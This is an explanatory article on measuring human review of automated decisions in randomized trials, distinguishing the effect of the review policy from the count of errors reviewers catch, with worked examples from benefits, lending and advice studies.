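# What randomized trials of human review measure: the effect of the review policy and the errors reviewers catch

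## Human review of automated decisions and the two questions asked about it

In human review of automated decisions, a person checks an algorithm's decision about a case and can change it. Benefits agencies, banks, employers and hospitals use human review, and many laws require it. An organization can run a randomized trial to find out what review achieves. It randomly assigns some cases to a process with human review (the review arm), lets the algorithm's output stand in the others (the automated-only arm), and compares the outcomes of the two groups. The comparison gives the total effect of the review policy, which is different from the number of mistakes that reviewers corrected.

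### How a case moves through the process

When someone claims a welfare benefit, they submit a form, software adds any other records the agency holds, and an algorithm produces an output, which may be "pay" or "refuse", a risk score, or a category of need. The algorithm may be a machine-learning model or a short list of fixed rules. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, treats both as automated decision-making in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). A routing rule then determines whether a person sees the output before it takes effect. After that, the agency issues its decision, which the claimant accepts or contests.

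A reviewer can enter at several points on this path. Under the strictest scheme nothing takes effect until a person approves it; in the taxonomy that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out, this is a human "in the loop". A human "on the loop" lets most outputs through and steps in on exceptions. (The taxonomy also has a human "over the loop", who sets objectives and watches aggregate performance, and so isn't reviewing cases at all in the sense that matters here.)

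Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) sends only some requests for an advance on a first Universal Credit payment to human review. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record from December 2025, a classifier scores each request for fraud risk, and an employee approves or declines the high-risk ones. DWP mixes in a control group of randomly chosen requests and hides the risk scores, so the employee does not know whether the model referred a request. Other requests go through automatically. Under a scheme like this, even a good reviewer cannot correct a bad output that the routing rule never sends over. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of how public bodies check their AI systems, says in discussing its own routing experiment that appointing competent reviewers is not enough, because oversight also depends on which outputs reach them.

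In an appeal, a human reviews the decision after it has taken effect, and only if somebody asks. A minister's reply in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2025) says that DWP tells claimants when it has automated a decision and how they can exercise their rights. Claimants in both arms of a trial can usually appeal, so "automated-only" describes how the agency reaches its first decision, and a human may still review the claim later.

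Automated-only processing means that the output takes effect without anyone considering the individual case. Uber's software, for example, suspended drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud or after poor customer reviews, and closed some permanently when the poor reviews persisted. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber nearly €825 million for this and for telling drivers too little about it, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (European Data Protection Board, October 2026). Uber has appealed.

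Even when a person is formally assigned to review a decision, it can be hard to tell whether the decision is reviewed or fully automated. Draft guidance from Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), treats a decision as solely automated unless a person with the authority and training to change it assesses it before it applies. Spot checks don't meet this standard because nobody assesses the unchecked decisions. When the ICO looked at employers who use automated recruitment tools, most believed that their hiring managers were meaningfully involved, but the evidence suggested otherwise. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a typical manager who studies the candidates the tool marks green and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. Similarly, in Robodebt, the Australian scheme that matched tax records against welfare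 claims to demand repayments, staff were formally responsible for validating the debt notices. The European Data Protection Supervisor recounts that many passed them along unexamined under targets that rewarded volume.

In a trial, the review arm consists of all the cases randomly assigned to the review process, including any that the reviewers don't actually read.

### The two questions

Someone who runs such a process can ask what changes when a case goes to human review. The pathway effect answers this question. It is the average effect of assignment to the review arm on some outcome, through every channel. Reviewers correct mistakes, but they also make their own and take time. At DWP, high-risk requests that an employee approves have a median payment delay one day longer than requests that go through automatically. A long queue may change how carefully reviewers read, and claimants who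 expect a person to check their papers may fill in the form differently or not apply.

The second question is how many of the algorithm's errors reviewers correct. Answering it means counting the corrections made during review, which requires knowing the algorithm's output, the final decision, and the correct decision in each case. The count does not include the effects of delay or deterrence, or the correct outputs that reviewers changed to incorrect ones.

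The two run together easily because catching errors is the reason most people give for having reviewers. If the results improve, reviewers must have caught errors; if reviewers caught errors, the results must have improved. Neither inference is safe. The vocabulary doesn't help. The EDPS defines "effective" oversight as human involvement with a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, which belongs to the question about what changes. The same office's checklist for EU institutions, the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), offers error detection rate and override frequency as indicators of performance, and in the next line asks institutions to measure the impact of oversight on the quality of decision-making. It gives no account of how these relate. (An override is any change a reviewer makes to the output, right or wrong, so its frequency alone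 answers neither question.)

DWP's fraud figures can cause a similar confusion. The department told MPs that over three years its model saved less than £5 million by identifying around 7,000 high-risk requests that staff rejected after review. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) sets that beside a much larger fall in annual fraud on advances, from perhaps £100 million to between £20 million and £85 million by 2021–22 and at most £60 million by 2024–25. The 7,000 is a count of reviewers' rejections, not of errors they caught, because in each case the reviewer agreed with the model's suspicion. The fall in fraud is a change in an outcome. DWP credits it to its whole suite of controls, but the comparison is between different years, so it also reflects anything else that changed. Neither figure can be calculated from the other. DWP says its wider controls indirectly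 prevented far more fraud than the model directly stopped, and a count of rejected requests would not include fraudsters who never applied.

### Why the difference matters: Green's critique

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) reviewed 41 policy documents from around the world that mandate or recommend human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green found that all of them rely on the same untested assumption, that people can oversee algorithmic decisions effectively.

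He thinks the evidence is mostly against it. People defer to automated advice even when other information contradicts it, a habit called automation bias, and training reduces the habit without removing it. London police officers using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches correct at three times the true rate. When people do override the advice, they tend to do so when they shouldn't. American judges often overrode their risk-assessment tools, usually to detain defendants whom the tool would have released. Explaining the algorithm's reasoning, a popular remedy, sometimes made people trust wrong outputs more. Twelve of the policies grant a right to ask for human intervention afterwards, but this leaves the burden on people whom the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to use the right.

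Green also objects that if everyone believes a person will catch the errors, an agency can adopt an algorithm it would otherwise have had to fix or drop, and the operator gets the blame when something goes wrong. After Detroit police arrested a man on a plainly mistaken facial recognition match, all three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it.

The case is strong as an argument about the burden of proof but weaker as a general finding that reviewers fail. Green cites an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors, and he calls the room for improvement an open empirical question. Much of his evidence comes from experiments in which people made predictions with algorithmic help, and it is hard to say how far those results apply to a trained caseworker who can read the file and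 make phone calls. Calling the judges' overrides harmful also assumes a view about which defendants should have gone free.

Green instead wants agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they use it, with empirical evidence for any human oversight they propose, and wants the public to review and approve the justification. An agency could offer an answer to either of the two questions as its evidence. A large number of caught errors would rebut the charge that reviewers can't spot mistakes, but it wouldn't show whether claimants end up better off once the reviewers' own mistakes and the delays are counted. A good trial result would be evidence that they do, and it might occur even if reviewers caught hardly any errors, for example because applicants filled out their forms more carefully. Green also observes that oversight policies lack a clear goal or measure of success, so they give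 an agency little guidance on which kind of evidence it must provide.

### Some ideas from the design of experiments

Discussing either question precisely requires a few concepts from statistics. The basic one is the *potential outcome*, the result a case would have under a given arm, whether or not it ever enters that arm. Suppose the agency cares about whether claimants fall behind on their rent within three months. Every claim then has two potential outcomes, one for each arm. Here are four invented claims.

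| Claim | In arrears if reviewed? | In arrears if automated-only? | Arm drawn | What the agency sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | yes | review | no arrears |
| B | no | no | automated-only | no arrears |
| C | yes | no | review | arrears |
| D | yes | yes | automated-only | arrears |

For claimant A, the algorithm would wrongly refuse the claim, but a reviewer would approve it. For C, the algorithm's decision is correct, but review delays the payment until after the rent is due. Review makes no difference to B or D. The agency never observes these effects, because each claim goes through only one arm and the other entry in its row remains unknown.

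*Random assignment* gets around the problem of the missing entries. If a lottery picks the arm, the choice has nothing to do with how difficult the claim is or how close the claimant is to arrears, so the two groups are alike on average before anyone processes them. Any later difference beyond what chance would produce comes from the arms. In the ordinary running of DWP's scheme, the model sends the riskiest requests to staff, so comparing those with the automatically approved ones would mix up the effect of review with whatever made the requests look risky. The department's random control group, as DWP reports it, doesn't isolate the effect of review either, because staff decide both the control requests and the high-risk ones. The published comparison, which found the model about three times better at finding fraud risk than random selection, measures how well the model selects risky requests.

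Researchers who study algorithms that advise people use the same framework, but their trials randomize something different. In the trials that Wang and Baiocchi (2026) analyse in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, a human always makes the decision, and researchers randomize whether that person sees the algorithm's recommendation. Trials of human review randomize whether a human gets involved, while the algorithm always produces an output. Wang and Baiocchi advise recording the algorithm's recommendation even when nobody acts on it, which also works well in trials of human review. For a reviewed claim, the record shows what the algorithm alone would have decided, but not whether the claimant would then have paid the rent.

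An *estimand* is the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate, defined by its cases, comparison and outcome. "Does review help?" is too vague to be an estimand. An example of one is the difference in the share of this year's claimants who would be in arrears after three months if all of them went through review instead of none. This precision matters because questions that sound identical can have different answers. Wang and Baiocchi separate the effect of algorithmic advice on someone who receives it for the first time from its effect on someone who has had it for every earlier decision, and a tool could help in one of these situations but not the other.

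An estimand is *identified* if data from unlimited cases under the design, together with stated assumptions, would determine a single value for it. A larger trial can estimate an identified quantity more precisely, but it doesn't help with a quantity that is not identified. Random assignment identifies the average of each arrears column in the table if the agency can follow up every claimant and each claim's result depends only on its own arm. A crowded review desk can violate the second condition. Random assignment does not identify how many claimants are like A, whom review kept out of arrears, because we never observe both entries in a row, however many claims the trial includes.

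### A running example

Suppose a benefits agency randomly assigns 20,000 claims to two arms of 10,000 each. In the automated-only arm, the algorithm's output becomes the decision. In the review arm, a caseworker looks at every claim along with the algorithm's output, and can keep or change that output. A separate panel then determines the right decision on each claim without knowing the output or the caseworker's decision.

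The algorithm is wrong on 1,000 claims in each arm, though a real lottery would not divide the errors so evenly. In the automated-only arm, the final decision is wrong on all 1,000 of those claims. In the review arm, caseworkers catch 500 of the errors and miss the other 500. They also change 200 correct outputs to wrong ones, so the final decision is wrong on 700 claims.

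## What random assignment to review identifies

In the running example, the final decision is wrong on 10% of claims in the automated-only arm and on 7% in the review arm. Without assuming anything about how good the reviewers are, the agency can conclude that review lowers the rate of wrong decisions by 3 percentage points if four premises hold: claims are assigned at random, they are analyzed by the arm assigned, outcomes are measured the same way in both arms, and one claim's assignment does not affect another claim's outcome.

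### The pathway effect, defined and derived

Let Y(review) and Y(automated) be a claim's potential outcomes in the two arms. The pathway effect is

E[Y(review) − Y(automated)]

where E means the average over all the claims in the trial. In the example, Y is 1 if the final decision is wrong and 0 if it is right, so a negative effect is good news. Y could just as well be rent arrears after three months, or the number of days until payment.

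Nobody sees both outcomes for the same claim. But the average of a difference equals the difference of the averages, so the pathway effect is also E[Y(review)] − E[Y(automated)], and the agency can learn each of those averages from a different group of claims. Write Z for the arm that the lottery draws. For the review arm,

E[Y | Z = review] = E[Y(review) | Z = review] = E[Y(review)]

The left-hand side is the average outcome among claims that drew review, which is 7%. The first equals sign holds if the recorded outcome for each of those claims is its Y(review). This requires the agency to analyse each claim under the arm it drew and measure outcomes the same way in both arms. It also requires that no claim's outcome depend on which arms the other claims drew. The second equals sign holds because random assignment makes the claims that drew review similar, on average, to all the claims in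 the trial. The same two steps turn the other arm's 10% into E[Y(automated)], and subtracting that from 7% gives −3 percentage points.

This difference is still subject to chance. With 10,000 claims per arm, its standard error is about 0.4 points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −3.8 to −2.2 points.

### What fails when a premise fails

Suppose a team leader distrusts the algorithm, spots 200 claims in the automated-only arm that the algorithm got wrong, and moves them to review. The automated-only arm now has 800 wrong decisions among 9,800 claims, or 8.2%. The caseworkers face 1,200 algorithmic errors, catch half of them as before, and wrongly change the same 200 correct outputs. That leaves 800 wrong decisions among 10,200 claims, or 7.8%. Review now seems to achieve almost nothing, although the caseworkers are as good as they were, because the claims they received included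 more algorithmic errors.

If the agency kept a log of the original assignments, it can still count those 200 claims in the automated-only arm. That arm then has 900 wrong decisions, and the difference is −2 points. This is closer to zero than −3 because some claims assigned to the automated-only arm were reviewed, but it is a sound estimate of the effect of assignment.

Analysts often break the rule about arms with good intentions, for example by excluding claims because nobody reviewed them. Suppose the caseworkers set aside 1,000 complicated claims, 400 of which the algorithm got wrong, and let the outputs stand. Without these claims, the analysis covers 9,000 claims with 600 algorithmic errors, a rate of 6.7% compared with 10% for all 10,000. Review would then appear to have eliminated a third of the errors, even if the caseworkers never changed any outputs.

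Measuring outcomes differently in the two arms can reverse the sign of the estimated effect. Suppose a quality team checks every decision in the review arm, but the agency learns of mistakes in the automated-only arm only when claimants appeal. If appeals expose 400 of that arm's 1,000 wrong decisions, the agency records an error rate of 4% there and 7% in the review arm, and concludes that review does harm. Timing can also make the measurements unequal. If the agency checks for rent arrears three months after each *decision*, and review delays decisions, it observes the two groups at different points in their tenancies. Counting the three months from the day of assignment avoids this.

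Interference occurs when what happens to one claim depends on where the others went, most obviously because they share a queue of busy caseworkers. Each claim then has a separate Y(review) for every way the lottery might have turned out. The trial still measures the difference between the arms when half the claims go to review, but moving from no review to universal review might change outcomes by a different amount.

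### The treatment-policy estimand

Clinical researchers estimate almost exactly this quantity when they use a "treatment policy" strategy. Patients in a drug trial may stop taking the pills, switch to something else, or add a second medicine. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common guidelines for drug regulators, calls these *intercurrent events*, which are events that happen after treatment begins and affect what later measurements mean or whether they exist. ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019) sets out several ways to handle them. Under the treatment policy strategy, researchers use a patient's outcome whether or not such an event occurred, and treat the event as part of what they are comparing. This measures the effect of a policy of prescribing the drug, including whatever patients then do with the prescription.

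In a trial of human review, the intercurrent events are events such as a caseworker skimming the file, a phone call to the claimant's landlord, or an appeal. The pathway effect includes all of them. An agency could instead ask what review would do if every caseworker read every page. This question uses one of ICH's "hypothetical" strategies, which concern outcomes in a scenario where the event doesn't happen. Random assignment to review doesn't identify the answer without further assumptions. ICH leaves open whether the effect of the policy is always the most relevant one for a decision. For an agency deciding whether to pay for a review desk, it seems to me hard to find a more relevant effect, because skimming and phone calls will also happen at the desk it pays for.

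ICH also separates intercurrent events from missing data. An appeal is an intercurrent event, and the claimant's later outcome still counts. If a claimant moves away and the agency loses touch, the outcome exists but is missing from the agency's data, so an analyst has to make assumptions about it. After a terminal event such as a patient's death, there are no further symptoms to measure, so the treatment-policy strategy cannot be applied to symptoms. Similarly, an application that never becomes a loan cannot default.

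### What the effect contains

Besides corrected decisions, spoiled decisions and delay, the pathway effect includes the results of any extra information caseworkers gather. A caseworker who rings a claimant about a payslip may discover an unrelated entitlement, which helps the claimant even if the original output stands. Claimants who know that a person was involved may also accept a refusal they would otherwise have appealed, or follow advice they would otherwise have ignored.

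A trial measures only the combined effect of corrected decisions, spoiled decisions and delay. Suppose that, among the 10,000 claims in the review arm, corrected decisions keep 120 claimants out of arrears, spoiled decisions push 40 into arrears, and delay pushes in another 60. The pathway effect on arrears is a reduction of 20 claimants, or 0.2 percentage points. If about a fifth of claimants fall into arrears anyway, the standard error is nearly 0.6 points, so a trial of this size couldn't distinguish the effect from zero. The agency might conclude that review has no effect on arrears, even though it kept 120 claimants out of arrears and pushed 100 others in.

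The total effect of having a review policy includes any effects that reviewing one case has on others. The no-interference premise rules these out, and when they occur, the comparison between arms captures them only partly. For example, if a caseworker notices that the algorithm misreads a certain kind of payslip and gets the fault fixed, claims in both arms benefit, so the benefit cancels out when the arms are compared.

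### Car loans: replacing the underwriter

Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, analyse an experiment of roughly this kind. A big American car lender launched an automated underwriting system in 2013 and randomly assigned each application to either the system or a human underwriter, with equal probability. According to Jansen, Nguyen and Shams's 2021 conference slides, about 2 million applications from some 4,000 dealerships were randomly assigned, and about 140,000 became loans.

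The humans in this experiment underwrote the loans themselves, using the lender's guidelines to put each borrower in a risk tier and set the interest rate for that tier. The machine fed the borrower's details into a regression equation, as Jansen and colleagues explain in the paper's online appendix. So the experiment measures the effect of replacing a person with a machine, not the effect of adding a person to check a machine. It also can't show how many errors reviewers catch, because the human arm had no algorithmic output to correct.

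Loans underwritten by humans earned a profit of 26.4% of the money invested, and the machine's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more, a 10.2% improvement. The machine's loans also had a default rate 1.6 points (6.8%) lower, even though their interest rates were 0.44 points higher on average. Many loans were still running when the data ended, so the researchers estimated part of their profit from predicted defaults. But the profit gap was still 2.5 points among the roughly 19,000 loans whose full term fell within the data, so the result doesn't seem to depend on those estimates.

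The gap was wider for complex loans, meaning those whose default was harder to predict. It was also wider for borrowers with low credit scores and high debts relative to income (5.3 points) than for those with high scores and low debts (2.6 points). The published abstract describes humans and machine as performing similarly on simple, low-risk loans, which does not quite fit the 2.6-point gap.

The lender required high-risk borrowers to get an exception and pay a higher rate if they wanted to borrow more than 125% of the car's value, so an underwriter who wanted to win the business had reason to favour risky loans just under that limit. On these loans, the machine's profit advantage rose to 7.5 points, and its advantage in three-year defaults was 8 points larger than on other loans close to the threshold. Indarte (2021), in a discussion of *Rise of the Machines*, notes that underwriters earned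 about $41 per contract, plus quarterly pay tied to how their loans performed. She asks whether complex loans are easier to manipulate, in which case the complexity result might reflect incentives as well as limited skill. The overall difference between the arms includes both, so a lender that paid its underwriters differently might see a different effect.

There is also a selection problem, because the lottery balanced the applications but the results describe only the roughly 7% that became loans. For an application to become a loan, the underwriter had to approve it and the lender's bid had to beat other lenders' bids in an auction. Both steps depended on who did the underwriting. The machine may have turned away borrowers who were going to default, which would be skill. Its higher rates may also have driven away borrowers with better offers elsewhere, leaving it with a riskier group and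 making its low default rate more impressive. The two sets of borrowers may therefore differ. Adjusting for recorded characteristics such as credit score and income leaves a profit gap of 2.4 points and a default gap of 2.1 points, but it can't account for unrecorded differences. Indarte wanted data on rejected applicants, to check that the arms started out balanced, and more detail on how the firm ran the lottery.

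One way around the problem is to choose an outcome that every application has, such as profit per application, counting zero when no loan results. This lottery identifies profit per application but not profit per funded loan. The published figures allow a rough guess at the machine's advantage per application. The machine underwrote 48.8% of a subset of about 122,000 funded loans. If applications split exactly evenly and the average loan was the same size in both arms, the machine's slightly smaller number of loans would cut its advantage from about 10% per loan to about 5% per application. A small departure from an even split would change that number.

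### Bank advice: a gain without a net correction

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to human review, because the bankers in the study saw an algorithm's assessment and had the final say. Working with a large German savings bank, the researchers trained a neural network to predict whether personal loans would default and to advise customers whether to invest in them. Then 27 bankers each considered ten loans from a pool of 24, saw the AI's risk rating but not its recommendation, and gave their own advice.

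The bankers' final recommendations matched the AI's only 70% of the time, yet their accuracy was 3 percentage points lower, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.23). With only 27 bankers, the estimate is imprecise, and the reported p-value implies a 95% interval from about 8 points worse to 2 points better. The study therefore found no clear loss of quality, but it did not show that there was none.

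Next, the researchers recruited 137 customers at two branches and gave them ten of the loans, with 100 euros to invest or keep on each. Customers decided once without advice and again after receiving it. A lottery determined whether the advice came from the AI alone, from a banker working with the AI, or from the same banker without any mention of the AI's role. The researchers excluded seven people who gave the same answer throughout, leaving 45, 42 and 43 customers in the three groups.

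On these ten loans, the AI and the bankers working with it were each right seven times. They gave different recommendations on two. On one, the AI advised against a loan that the borrower repaid, and the bankers corrected it. On the other, the AI rightly recommended investing and the bankers advised against it. The bankers caught one error and introduced one, so the *net correction* (caught errors minus introduced errors, as a share of all cases) is zero.

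Customers nonetheless followed the advice more often when a banker was involved, by 15.5 percentage points in the main analysis of 869 decisions. The cleanest evidence comes from the four loans on which both groups received the same recommendation and risk rating. On those loans, customers followed the banker-with-AI 79.2% of the time and the AI alone 68.3% of the time. The advice on all four was right, so the banker's involvement raised the share of right decisions by about 11 percentage points, even though the bankers had changed nothing.

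Customers also gained money. Yang and colleagues report a 44.92% increase in the final payoff, but this figure needs careful reading because it comes from a regression on the logarithm of the payoff plus one. Anyone who invested in a loan that defaulted got nothing, and a change from 0 to 100 euros is very large on a logarithmic scale. Raising the payoff from 0 to 100 euros in 8 of every 100 decisions would produce the same coefficient, but it would raise the average payoff by only 8 euros, when the overall average is about 111. The gain appeared only among the riskier loans, which is consistent with customers heeding a banker's warning and keeping their money.

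The two groups also read different descriptions of their adviser. Participants assigned to the banker were told that the bank's commission structure gave the banker no reason to mislead them, which may explain part of the effect. In a follow-up online experiment with 87 usable participants, the researchers gave both groups identical advice and much more similar descriptions. The effect on following advice was 7.1 points, about half as large as before but still distinguishable from zero.

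Whether this reaction helps customers depends on the advice. On one of the ten loans, both advisers recommended investing and the borrower defaulted. A customer who trusted the banker more would therefore have been more likely to lose the 100 euros.

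## Counting the errors reviewers catch

With only ten loans, it was easy to see that the German bankers caught one error and introduced one. An agency with 10,000 reviewed claims has to count the errors caught and introduced using its records and fresh judgements about which decisions were right. Shortcuts in either can make reviewers look much better or worse than they are.

### Four outcomes and four rates

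To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose every output in the running example is either "pay" or "refuse", so changing a wrong output always makes it right. Each claim in the review arm then ends in one of four ways.

| | Caseworker changes the output | Caseworker keeps the output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output wrong | error caught: 500 | error missed: 500 | 1,000 |
| Output right | error introduced: 200 | right output left alone: 8,800 | 9,000 |
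| Total | 700 | 9,300 | 10,000 |

The agency can calculate four rates from these counts:

- Capture rate = caught / (caught + missed) = 500 / 1,000 = 50%
- Introduced-error rate = introduced / (introduced + left alone) = 200 / 9,000 = 2.2%
- Override rate = (caught + introduced) / all claims = 700 / 10,000 = 7%
- Share of overrides that were right = caught / (caught + introduced) = 500 / 700 = 71%

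The introduced-error rate of 2.2% is much lower than the capture rate of 50%, but it applies to nine times as many claims. Suppose the agency buys a better algorithm that is wrong on only 200 claims in 10,000, and the caseworkers keep the same capture and introduced-error rates. They now catch 100 errors and introduce about 218, so only 31% of their overrides are right, even though they are as good as before at telling correct decisions from wrong ones.

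If there are more than two possible outputs, a reviewer can also replace one wrong answer with another. The decision is still wrong, so this kind of override should be counted with the missed errors. In an experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants who rejected an AI's wrong suggestion on questions where the AI had low confidence got the answer right only 28.9% of the time.

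### What an override rate can tell an agency

The override rate is popular because people can calculate it without knowing the right answers. For the same reason, it reveals very little about capture. If caseworkers change 700 outputs, the capture rate could be 70%, if all 700 were wrong, or zero, if all 700 were right. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) gives another example. If an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time, their final accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%.

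A higher override rate doesn't show that reviewers can tell wrong outputs from right ones either. A caseworker who changed 30% of the 10,000 outputs at random would catch about 300 of the 1,000 errors and make about 2,700 correct decisions wrong.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found something close to this in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They showed 240 people an AI's verdicts on whether used cars were overpriced, then asked them to judge for themselves. Each person judged 16 listings. Three car experts had determined the right answers without seeing the verdicts, and the researchers chose listings so that the AI was right on exactly 75% of them. Participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of the 3,840 trials. These overrides corrected the AI in 9.7% of all trials and replaced a right verdict with a wrong one in 20.8%. The capture rate was therefore about 39%, only 8 points higher than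 if participants had overridden the AI at random equally often. Participants' final answers were right 64% of the time, so they would have done better by always agreeing with the AI.

Mishra and colleagues also varied how much participants saw. Some saw only a verdict, while others saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, with written explanations. The second group caught fewer errors (35.4% against 43.8%, a difference that could be chance) but was right more often overall (66.9% against 61.8%) because it overturned fewer correct verdicts. An agency that chose between these displays by capture rate alone would therefore pick the one with lower overall accuracy.

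Subtracting the introduced-error rate from the capture rate gives a quick check on discernment, because someone who overrides at random scores zero on average. The car judges score about 11 points, and the caseworkers in the running example score 48. This comparison comes from signal detection theory, which considers how often an observer spots a real signal together with how often they raise a false alarm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies the theory to people who monitor AI systems.

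A low override rate is a bit more informative, because reviewers can't catch more errors than they make overrides. RisCanvi is a tool that predicts whether prison inmates in Catalonia will reoffend. According to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, officials agree with it 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of its positive predictions prove correct. If the tool flags more than about 4% of inmates, officials must be letting some of the wrong flags stand. (This treats a flag as wrong whenever the inmate doesn't reoffend, which is a harsh standard for a forecast of risk.)

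### What the count requires

The agency has to save the algorithm's output before the caseworker does anything to the claim. Suppose a caseworker notices that the software misread a payslip, corrects the figure and reruns the algorithm, which now gives the right output. If the database keeps only the latest output, the record shows a caseworker agreeing with a correct algorithm. If half of the 500 catches happen this way, the agency will find 250 caught errors and 500 missed ones, and will report a capture rate of 33% instead of 50%.

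The agency also needs a reference answer, such as the independent panel's decision in the running example. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) shows how much that independence can matter. It describes an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria. The AI's scores differed by 0.55 points on average from reference scores that a researcher set after reading both the experts' ratings and the AI's commentary. They differed by 0.85 points from the ratings the experts gave before seeing the AI's scores. Part of the gap may reflect errors by the experts, since all 12 overlooked a mistake about cell division that the AI spotted. But if the reference answer leans towards the algorithm, the agency will also count some genuine catches as introduced errors.

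The most damaging shortcut is to obtain reference answers only for the overridden claims, which researchers may do because expert panels are expensive and overrides are the visible changes. In the running example, the panel would examine 700 claims and find that caseworkers were right on 500 and wrong on 200. It would not examine the 500 errors that caseworkers missed. The capture rate and the introduced-error rate calculated from these records would both be 100%, however many errors caseworkers had missed. The capture rate would be 500 out of 500, and the introduced-error rate would be 200 out of 200, because the only right outputs in the records are the 200 that caseworkers changed to wrong ones.

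Medical researchers call this *verification bias*. Doctors usually offer a prostate biopsy only to men whose blood level of a protein called PSA is above some threshold, so they know little about how many men below it have cancer, as *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* explains. Researchers who use only the men who had biopsies overestimate the PSA test's sensitivity, which is the share of cancers it detects and the counterpart of a capture rate.

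To avoid the bias, the panel must also judge claims that no caseworker changed. It could judge a random sample of 1,000 of the 10,000 claims, in which it should find about 50 caught errors and 50 missed ones, and estimate the capture rate at 50%, give or take 10 points. Or it could judge all 700 overrides plus a random sample of the other 9,300 claims, and scale up the errors found in that sample. But this second sample can't be too small. Among 100 untouched claims, the panel would expect about five errors but could easily find two or nine. Since each would count as 93 errors, finding two would imply a capture rate of 73%, and finding nine would imply 37%.

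Statistical corrections exist for studies that have already checked an unrepresentative set of cases. *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) compares and extends methods that assume the checked cases resemble the unchecked ones once the analyst accounts for the recorded facts. Choosing cases at random makes this true by design, but a supervisor who picks claims that "look odd" may be using information that isn't in the records. The simulation study on PSA-style testing also found the corrections inadequate when there are few false negatives, the medical counterpart of missed errors.

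Judging the untouched claims by a weaker standard also causes problems. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of a lung scan for blood clots in which only 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the definitive test. For the other 74, the researchers relied on whether any evidence of a clot appeared later. An agency does much the same if it sends overrides to a panel but counts every other decision as right unless the claimant appeals.

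Even a good panel makes mistakes. In most claims, the output was right and the caseworker left it alone, so a small error rate on these claims has a large effect on the measured capture rate. If the panel wrongly faulted 2% of these 8,800 outputs, it would add 176 missed errors that didn't exist, and the capture rate would appear to be 43%.

### Is a caught error something the reviewer caused?

The agency identifies a caught error by comparing the output, the final decision and the reference answer. To say that the caseworker *prevented* a wrong decision, it must also assume that the output would have stood without the caseworker. That assumption is safe for the first decision on a claim, because outputs in the automated-only arm take effect unchanged. It is less safe for what happens to the claim later.

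Suppose claimants would have appealed 200 of the 500 caught errors and won within four months. Counted on the day of the decision, caseworkers have prevented 500 wrong decisions, but counted six months later they have prevented only 300, because appeals would have corrected the rest. They have still spared those 200 claimants an appeal and up to four months without money. People contest refusals, but few contest a payment they shouldn't have received, so catching a wrongful payment is more likely to have a lasting effect on whether the decision is right.

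When two people review claims in sequence, it is harder to measure what each one adds. Suppose a supervisor reads every claim after the caseworker, and each of them would catch a random half of the errors they see. Out of 1,000 errors, the caseworker catches 500 and the supervisor catches 250 of the remaining 500, so together they stop 750. Without the caseworker, the supervisor would have caught 500 alone. Removing either person would therefore let only 250 more errors through, although the log shows twice as many catches for the caseworker as for the supervisor. If both would spot the same 500 easy errors, the log would still show 500 catches for the caseworker, but removing the caseworker would change nothing. The total, 750 in the first case and 500 in the second, is a sound measure of what the pair achieve compared with no review, but working out what each person adds requires knowing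 what the other would have caught alone.

Reviewers can also catch errors by luck. A caseworker who rolls dice to pick 7% of claims for overriding will catch about 70 errors and introduce about 630. The caseworker did cause the right decision in those 70 cases, but the catches are not evidence of skill. Similarly, a caseworker who distrusts everyone from a certain street will sometimes be right about a fraudulent claim. The four-way count can reveal random overriding through the large number of introduced errors, but it doesn't record why a caseworker made any single catch.

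Missed errors are similarly ambiguous. A caseworker may have doubted the output and deferred to it anyway, or may have reached the same wrong conclusion independently. Some experiments separate these cases by recording the person's own answer before showing the algorithm's. But *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when the person's first answer matches the algorithm's, researchers can't infer whether the person relied on the algorithm. The method also changes the review policy, because caseworkers must commit to an answer before seeing the output.

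### Experiments with known errors

Researchers don't need a panel if they use cases whose answers they already know. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how well American high-school students had done on a national maths test. Participants saw a short profile of each student and a recommended prediction, which came from either a statistical model or another person and was nearly identical in both cases. The researchers randomly assigned 108 participants to a group in which the recommendation became the prediction, and 184 to a group that could adjust it. Each participant completed the task for 20 students and could earn a bonus for accuracy.

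The participants who could adjust the recommendations did so 63% of the time, so they weren't simply approving them. But they made the predictions slightly worse. The average error was 18.0 percentiles in their group and 17.4 in the group that had to accept the recommendations (p = 0.04).

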